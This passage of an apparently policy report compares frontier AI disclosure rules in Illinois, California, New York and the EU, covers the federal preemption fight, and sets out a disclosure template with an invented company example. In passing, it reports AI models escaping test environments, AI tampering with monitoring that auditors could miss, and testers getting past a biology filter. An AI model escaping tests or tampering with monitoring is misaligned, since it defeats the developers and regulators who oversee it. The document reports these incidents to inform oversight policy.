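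Unlike the reviews under Anthropic's voluntary rules, the Illinois audit happens every year regardless of redactions. But while METR judged the evidence for a risk rating, the audit checks compliance, so a company could pass by following every step of a poor framework. The audit also doesn't expand what companies must disclose, so if the law doesn't require customer numbers, a company can pass without reporting any.

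Illinois also has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, puts it at 72 hours for most critical safety incidents and 24 hours for an imminent threat to life. When an incident must be reported in both states, the company will in practice have to meet the Illinois deadline.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois copied New York's penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

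### Attempts to override the state laws

No federal statute had overridden these state duties by early December 2026. On 2 December, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, that is, overrides state law on the same subject.

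The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. Under Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, the attorney general had to form a task force to challenge these laws, and states with "onerous" AI laws became ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled by May, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

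In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that some state AI laws are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the opposing view of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, that neither the president nor the commission has authority to override state law. Lawsuits over Colorado's AI law might have tested some of these arguments, but the state replaced the law in May before any court ruled.

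The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It covers models above the same 10²⁶ threshold as SB 53. The original text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

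On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would leave stricter state laws in force. She had not yet released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Politico reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Trahan's party will control both chambers of Congress from January.

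The choice between the two versions could decide whether a state may go beyond current disclosure rules. If California required monthly usage figures for each model, a developer could argue under the original text that this was a new obligation in risk transparency. Under floor preemption, the state could defend the requirement as a stronger protection.

Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, argues that inconsistent state rules are costly, especially for smaller businesses. This is a serious objection to having 50 different rules for chatbots, but a weaker one to the current rules for system cards. The state laws on frontier models share a template, California accepts an existing card as compliance, and few small businesses train models with 10²⁶ operations. Deadlines for reporting incidents differ more, and a single federal deadline and reporting form would save work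 without reducing what the public learns.

### Enforcement and implementation so far

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal information requests later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. Some concerned security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

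The Commission did not name the companies that received the safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had escaped test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. It had learned of some cases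 from the press, and Virkkunen said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

Three months after enforcement began, the regulator entitled to receive incident reports still lacked a basic count of incidents. It can't get one from individual reports unless companies report every incident and describe incidents consistently. Virkkunen said the AI Office was still analysing the replies to its August requests, and that it could open formal investigations but always requested information first.

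On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the state's law within two months. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the ideas under consideration. One is to add loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack to the definition of a critical safety incident. Another is to have independent organisations verify developers' transparency reports and risk assessments.

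Before the agencies finished their work, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence when policymakers risk acting too early or too late. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. It also identifies several choices that California still has to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents.

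These choices matter because much of SB 53 depends on words such as "summary" and "extent". If officials accept a one-sentence account of outside testing, other developers will have little reason to write more. Singer and colleagues also say California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which fits the Commission's experience in Europe.

The guide's contributors know the field well, but three have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the result. One writer now works at Cal OES, which receives the reports, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The guide discloses these moves and states that the work was complete before they happened.

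The state's recommendations followed on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. They would also let the state order the emergency shutdown of a model and limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Developers would have to disclose more about automated AI research, which could make some information on internal deployment public for the first time. Most of the proposals would need new legislation. None of the governor's headline proposals would require companies to disclose their customers, usage volume or government contracts.

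## Proposals for standard disclosure content

A common format for disclosing customers, usage and institutional responses would have to be voluntary until the law changes. Four published proposals would each standardise a different kind of document: companies' financial and sustainability reports, reports on a single test, regular reports on one model, and outside audits of a whole company.

### Four proposals compared

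Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a July draft, would add information about AI to the reports that companies already write for investors and other stakeholders. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. Its draft applies to any company that develops or uses AI, so both OpenAI and a bank could follow it. Companies would disclose, for example, who on the board oversees AI and what percentage of revenue comes from high-risk uses such as hiring decisions, policing or critical infrastructure. In *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, the post that launched the draft, Partnership on AI argues that companies need guidance on applying existing reporting standards to AI rather than a new standard.

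This approach works less well for private companies, which have fewer public reports to add to. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies can now avoid public disclosure by raising very large sums from private investors.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 questions in six groups, some of which are alternatives that depend, for instance, on whether people or software graded the answers. A developer would state which version it tested, which safeguards were on, how many times it ran the test and what result would have ruled out a dangerous capability. The developer would also report any notable disagreements over what the results meant. The checklist measures how well a developer reports a test, so a poor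 test could get a full score if it is clearly described.

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, propose that developers regularly publish a report on each model or family of models. They took the idea from social media companies, which publish regular figures on government requests and deleted posts. The proposed report has 100 fields, drawn from the 2023 Transparency Index. Developers would keep any empty fields visible and, if possible, explain why they are empty. Partner platforms, such as cloud marketplaces, would also carry the report so that their customers can see it. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) then put this kind of reporting into practice.

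*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine a developer's models, computing hardware and management together. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

| | Disclosure recommendations | STREAM | Transparency reports | Frontier audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Investors, then other stakeholders | Safety researchers, governments and other experts | The public, including customers and researchers | The board and executives in full; the public in summary |
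| Unit | Company | One test of one model | Model or model family | Company |
| Fields | Governance, strategy, risk management, metrics and targets | 28 questions on how a test worked and what it showed | 100 fields on resources, the model and its use | Scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations |
| Schedule | That of the company's existing reports | With each model report | Regular, with no fixed interval | Regular reviews, reviews after major events, and continuous monitoring |
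| Verification | None beyond existing reporting rules | Outsiders score the report; a third party vouches for withheld details | None built in | Independent auditors, under an oversight body |
| Deployment footprint | Partly: revenue from high-risk uses, and risks from customers and suppliers | No | Yes: routes, applications, sectors, countries and usage | Partly: auditors see custom versions, but there is no public count of customers |
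| Institutional responses | Partly: legal and regulatory risks, with no dated record | No | Partly: government inquiries | No |

Only the transparency reports cover the deployment footprint in any detail, and none of the four includes a full record of institutional responses. Partnership on AI addresses use more directly in a separate study. It reviewed more than 150 documents to measure how well 13 developers share usage information and report incidents and policy violations, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

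Companies may not fill in every field of a standard report. When Bommasani and colleagues assembled a sample report from the best existing disclosures, they found nothing from any major developer for 18 of the 100 fields, including several on usage and impact. They also examined six government policies from the United States, Canada, the EU and the G7, none of which covered disclosure of downstream applications, affected market sectors, figures by country or government inquiries.

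### What counts as material

In financial reporting, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. Partnership on AI uses this definition and distinguishes two kinds of materiality. Financial materiality concerns the decisions of investors and lenders. Impact materiality concerns readers such as governments and civil society groups, who want to know how a company affects people and the environment. The EU's sustainability standards require companies to consider both.

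Whether a fact is material therefore depends on who is reading and what they have to decide. Suppose a hospital is choosing software to draft its discharge letters. The developer of the underlying model knows that, since the last update, the model has refused to write 3% of letters because its filter misclassifies instructions for strong painkillers as drug misuse. The developer also knows that 60 of the country's 200 hospitals use products built on the model.

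The refusals are material to the hospital. If it discharges 400 patients a day, its staff would have to write about 12 letters a day by hand, which might be enough to make it choose another product. The fact that 60 other hospitals rely on the same model would be less likely to make it reject a good product.

A health regulator might reach the opposite conclusion. Each hospital will notice the refusals and can deal with them, so the regulator may not need to act. But if an update made the model leave out doses, the fault could reach 30% of the country's hospitals on the same day. Knowing this, the regulator might examine the model itself instead of inspecting products one at a time.

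An investor may not care about either fact. If the 60 hospitals bring in $3 million of the developer's $3 billion in revenue, they account for 0.1% of it. A financial report could therefore properly omit the fact the regulator needs most, but a report based on impact materiality should include it.

A materiality rule has the weakness of letting the company decide what its readers need. Anthropic in effect judged materiality when it refused to give usage figures for outside products to the Transparency Index, and a health regulator could reasonably disagree with that judgement. A fixed list of fields takes the decision away from the company, but it also requires some facts that nobody will use. Allison-Hope and Wallace give benchmark scores as an example of information that can help customers and researchers but is unlikely to mean much to investors.

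The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had a similar debate. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) reports that SEC chair Paul Atkins responded coolly to the committee's proposal. He argued that under existing rules, which rest on general principles, investors already learn how AI affects companies, and that the SEC should "resist the temptation to adopt prescriptive disclosure requirements" for each new development.

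Some evidence gives readers a reason to want companies to answer some questions they didn't choose, rather than rely on the companies' judgement alone. Strauss and colleagues examined more than 7,800 filings about AI on Form 8-K, which US companies use to report significant events between their regular reports. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. This doesn't prove that the companies hid anything, because AI may have brought them mostly good news. Finding out would require comparing the filings with what happened at each company.

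A format could combine both approaches by requiring every developer to answer a short, fixed list of questions and include any other information that is material.

### Auditing what a company can't publish

Some material facts, such as the names of power stations that use a model or the weaknesses of its monitoring, don't belong in a public document. Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor check such facts and write a full report for the company's board and executives, and sometimes for regulators. The company could then publish a summary, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

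Readers of the summary would also need to know how thorough the audit was, so Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels". They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Length and rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | One system, with filters on and off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Other systems, gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
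| 2: moderate | Several systems; samples of training and testing logs; past incidents; staff from several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in systems outside the sample, and sustained concealment |
| 3: high | Every model, system and decision, including internal messages about safety | Several years; several million dollars a year | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
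| 4: very high | The same, plus checks on hardware and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to cheat |

Suppose a developer claims that its filters against biological weapons run for every user. An auditor at level 1 might test the public app and accurately report that the filters work there. But if the filters were off for contractors, as they were at Anthropic for eleven months, the audit would miss this because it covered only the app. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness". An auditor at level 2 would find the gap only if the contractors' platform was in the sample. An auditor at level 3 would probably find it, because every company activity is in scope.

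An audit can also become outdated. If the developer loosens a filter a week later, the auditor's conclusion may no longer apply, even though the model is the same. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to specify the model version, safeguards and release route it depends on, and to be flagged or downgraded when any of these changes materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material. A developer that adjusted its filters every week would rarely have a valid certification if the threshold were too low, but if it were too high, customers could rely on an audit of a product that had since changed substantially.

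In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 immediately achievable. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Level 4 is meant for situations with very little trust, such as checking whether the United States and China are complying with an AI safety agreement.

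The public can't see the hidden facts at any of these levels, so readers have to trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors who depend on developers for their income will hesitate to criticise them. They call for new ways to pay auditors and for a body to oversee them, modelled on the one the US created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from the proposal, which is a reason to treat their cost estimates with care. But the contractors' filters show that the problem the paper describes is real.

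McCaslin and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for individual tests. If publishing a detail could help someone build a weapon, the developer would give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the model report. The statement would confirm what the developer did in one test, but not whether the filters ran on every route.

### A short template

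The template below combines the four proposals with Charnock and colleagues' questions on internal use. The last column gives each field's source, and "synthesis" marks the parts that come from none of these proposals. The proposals rarely specify a deadline or verifier for individual fields, so most entries in the deadline and verifier columns are also synthesis.

| Field | Unit | Disclosure tier | Update trigger | Verifier | Origin |
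|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Release routes and the safeguards on each | Model | Public | A route or its safeguards change | Auditor | Routes: transparency reports. Safeguards by route: synthesis |
| 2. Version and safeguards in each test | Model | Public; dangerous details to a government institute | A new test or version | The institute | STREAM |
| 3. Monthly requests and the share monitored | Model, by route | Public, rounded | Every three months | Auditor, from billing records and logs | Usage: transparency reports. Share monitored: synthesis |
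| 4. Customers by sector and country | Model | Public as ranges; names to a regulator | Every six months | Auditor, with data from cloud partners | Sectors and countries: transparency reports. Ranges: synthesis |
| 5. Revenue from high-risk uses | Company | Public | Annual report | Financial auditor | Disclosure recommendations |
| 6. Internal use | Company | Public summary; details to an auditor | Every 90 days, or a major model change | Auditor | Charnock and colleagues' questions |
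| 7. Outside testers' disagreements, and fixes | Model | Public | A new finding or fix | The tester | Disagreements: STREAM. Fixes: synthesis |
| 8. Consulted groups, their requests and the results | Company | Public | Each consultation | The groups | Disclosure recommendations |
| 9. Institutional responses | Company | Public, with a delay if necessary | A response or its outcome | Links to the institutions' own statements | Government inquiries: transparency reports. Other responses: synthesis |
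| 10. Audit scope, level and expiry | Company | Public summary; full report to the board | A new audit or a material change | Oversight body | Frontier audits |

Larkfield is an invented company that sells one model, Lark, through its own app, an API and a partner's cloud. It might complete the template as follows.

| Field | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Routes and safeguards | App, API and partner cloud. Biology and cybersecurity filters are on for all three. |
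| 2. Tests | Biology benchmark: Lark 3.2, filters off, five runs, average score 41%. |
| 3. Requests and monitoring | App: 40 million, all monitored. API: 50 million, 80% monitored. Partner cloud: 10 million, none monitored. |
| 4. Customers | Health care: 50 to 249. Banking: 10 to 49. Water supply: withheld for security; the regulator has the list. Largest markets: India, Germany and Kenya. |
| 5. High-risk uses | 12% of revenue, mostly from health care and hiring. |
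| 6. Internal use | Writing and testing code. Longest task without human input: six hours. An expert reviews 70% of changes to the training process. |
| 7. Outside testers | A tester got past the biology filter in 12 of 200 attempts. After a fix, the same tester got past it in 1 of 200. The tester considers the remaining risk higher than Larkfield does. |
| 8. Consulted groups | A nurses' union asked for a warning when a letter omits the date to stop a drug (accepted) and a ban on use in emergency triage (refused; Larkfield will require a nurse to review each decision). |
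| 9. Responses | 14 May 2026: a data protection agency opened an inquiry into stored API requests. 2 September 2026: it closed the inquiry without a penalty. |
| 10. Audit | Level 1, covering Lark 3.2 in the app only. Expires on 1 March 2027, or earlier if the filters change. |

A hospital whose letter-writing software runs on the partner cloud would need to read several of these entries together. According to the first, the filters are on in that cloud. But Larkfield monitors none of the cloud's 10 million monthly requests, and the audit covered only the app, so no outsider has checked that claim. The hospital could ask its vendor to switch to the API, or ask Larkfield to include the cloud in its next audit.

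A health regulator would probably start with the fourth entry and ask for the names the range covers. It might also ask about the union's refused request, since Larkfield says nurses will review triage decisions but may have no way to enforce that review in a product that another company sells.

### Objections to a common format

#### Box-ticking

A company can fill in every field of a template and still tell readers very little. Hugging Face already has a standard template for model cards, but only 376 of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined had any safety-specific fields. The safety sections often gave general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, without describing a test or an observed failure. User demand didn't seem to help, since a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its documentation covered safety and governance.

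The safety sections on Hugging Face are optional, however, so this is better evidence against a voluntary template than against a required one. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a stricter format on large social media platforms, requiring them to publish figures on their content moderators by language. Bommasani and colleagues note that X, formerly Twitter, reported more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English, but no more than two for each of several other languages, including Dutch, Italian and Polish. If the law had required only a description of its moderation team, X could have left out these numbers.

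Precisely defined fields can still distort behaviour. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that people who must meet a target will work on improving the measure instead of what it was supposed to measure. Larkfield could raise the share of requests it monitors by running a cheap detector that misses most misuse. An auditor could discourage this by publishing how many planted test cases the detector catches.

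Outsiders can also check whether the answers have substance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM to assess three frontier model reports from spring 2025. The reports predate the standard, so they provide a baseline for judging whether later reports improve.

#### Cost to smaller developers

A fixed cost is a much greater burden for a small company. A level 1 audit would cost a developer with $10 million in revenue between 3% and 6% of that revenue, compared with at most 0.006% for a developer with $10 billion. If every developer had to pay for an audit, large companies would gain an advantage unrelated to safety.

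The rest of the template should be much cheaper to complete, since a small company with one model can take most of the figures from its billing records. But collecting comparable figures still takes work. Bommasani and colleagues note that social media companies spent substantial sums on transparency reporting, and they did not factor such costs into their own proposal. They argue that a single report could save money for developers that have to comply with rules in several countries. The savings may be modest, because the six policies they examined together covered only 43 of the report's 100 fields, and a developer would have to complete the other 57 as well.

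Partnership on AI would let smaller companies publish less, depending on their size, complexity and exposure to AI. Exposure matters because a company with 20 employees might supply the model used by half of a country's emergency call centres. A reasonable rule would require the basic fields from every frontier developer and an audit only from those with high revenue or many customers in high-risk sectors.

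#### Longer documents that fewer people read

A standard format could also produce longer reports without making them more useful. Partnership on AI warns that unnecessary detail can hide material information, and notes that the main reporting standards let companies omit any required disclosure that would not be material. The 100 fields of a transparency report would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

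Publishing a report doesn't guarantee useful information about a particular subject. Partnership on AI cites a KPMG finding that 96% of the world's 250 largest companies report on sustainability. But in *Companies Are Using AI More Than Ever*, it reviewed what 50 of the world's largest companies disclosed about AI in their formal reports and concluded that readers needed more consistent and comparable information. In *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST*, about a draft US documentation standard, Partnership on AI warns that transparency becomes "performative" if only specialists can understand the documents. It recommends plain-language examples and trials with companies outside the technology industry.

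A short summary with links to the details would help, but developers shouldn't be free to choose its contents. OpenAI, for example, left UK AISI's finding out of the key points in its GPT-6 Astra card. If the first page had a fixed field for outside testers' most serious findings, OpenAI would have had to include the finding or leave an obvious gap.

#### Publishing less once a minimum exists

Companies that now publish more than the law requires might cut back to a new minimum, especially if their lawyers see a legal risk in every extra sentence. The history of social media reports gives this concern only limited support. According to Bommasani and colleagues, 6 companies published transparency reports in 2012, more than 60 in 2015 and 88 by 2021. New voluntary reporting by major platforms then fell steeply.

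That decline began before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022, so the law can't have started it. It may have happened because most of the large platforms willing to publish reports were already doing so. X stopped updating its voluntary transparency page but still filed the report that the EU required, so the legal minimum preserved information that the public might otherwise have lost.

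The evidence from AI companies covers a much shorter period. California's law requires very little, and OpenAI's card from September, eight months after the law took effect, still discloses far more than it requires. This suggests that a low minimum does not immediately make companies publish less, but OpenAI could still publish less after a lawsuit or a change of management.

A common format would at least make it easier to notice when a developer discloses less than it did before. If Larkfield reported in March that it monitored 80% of requests and left the field blank in June, a customer could compare the two versions and ask what had changed.
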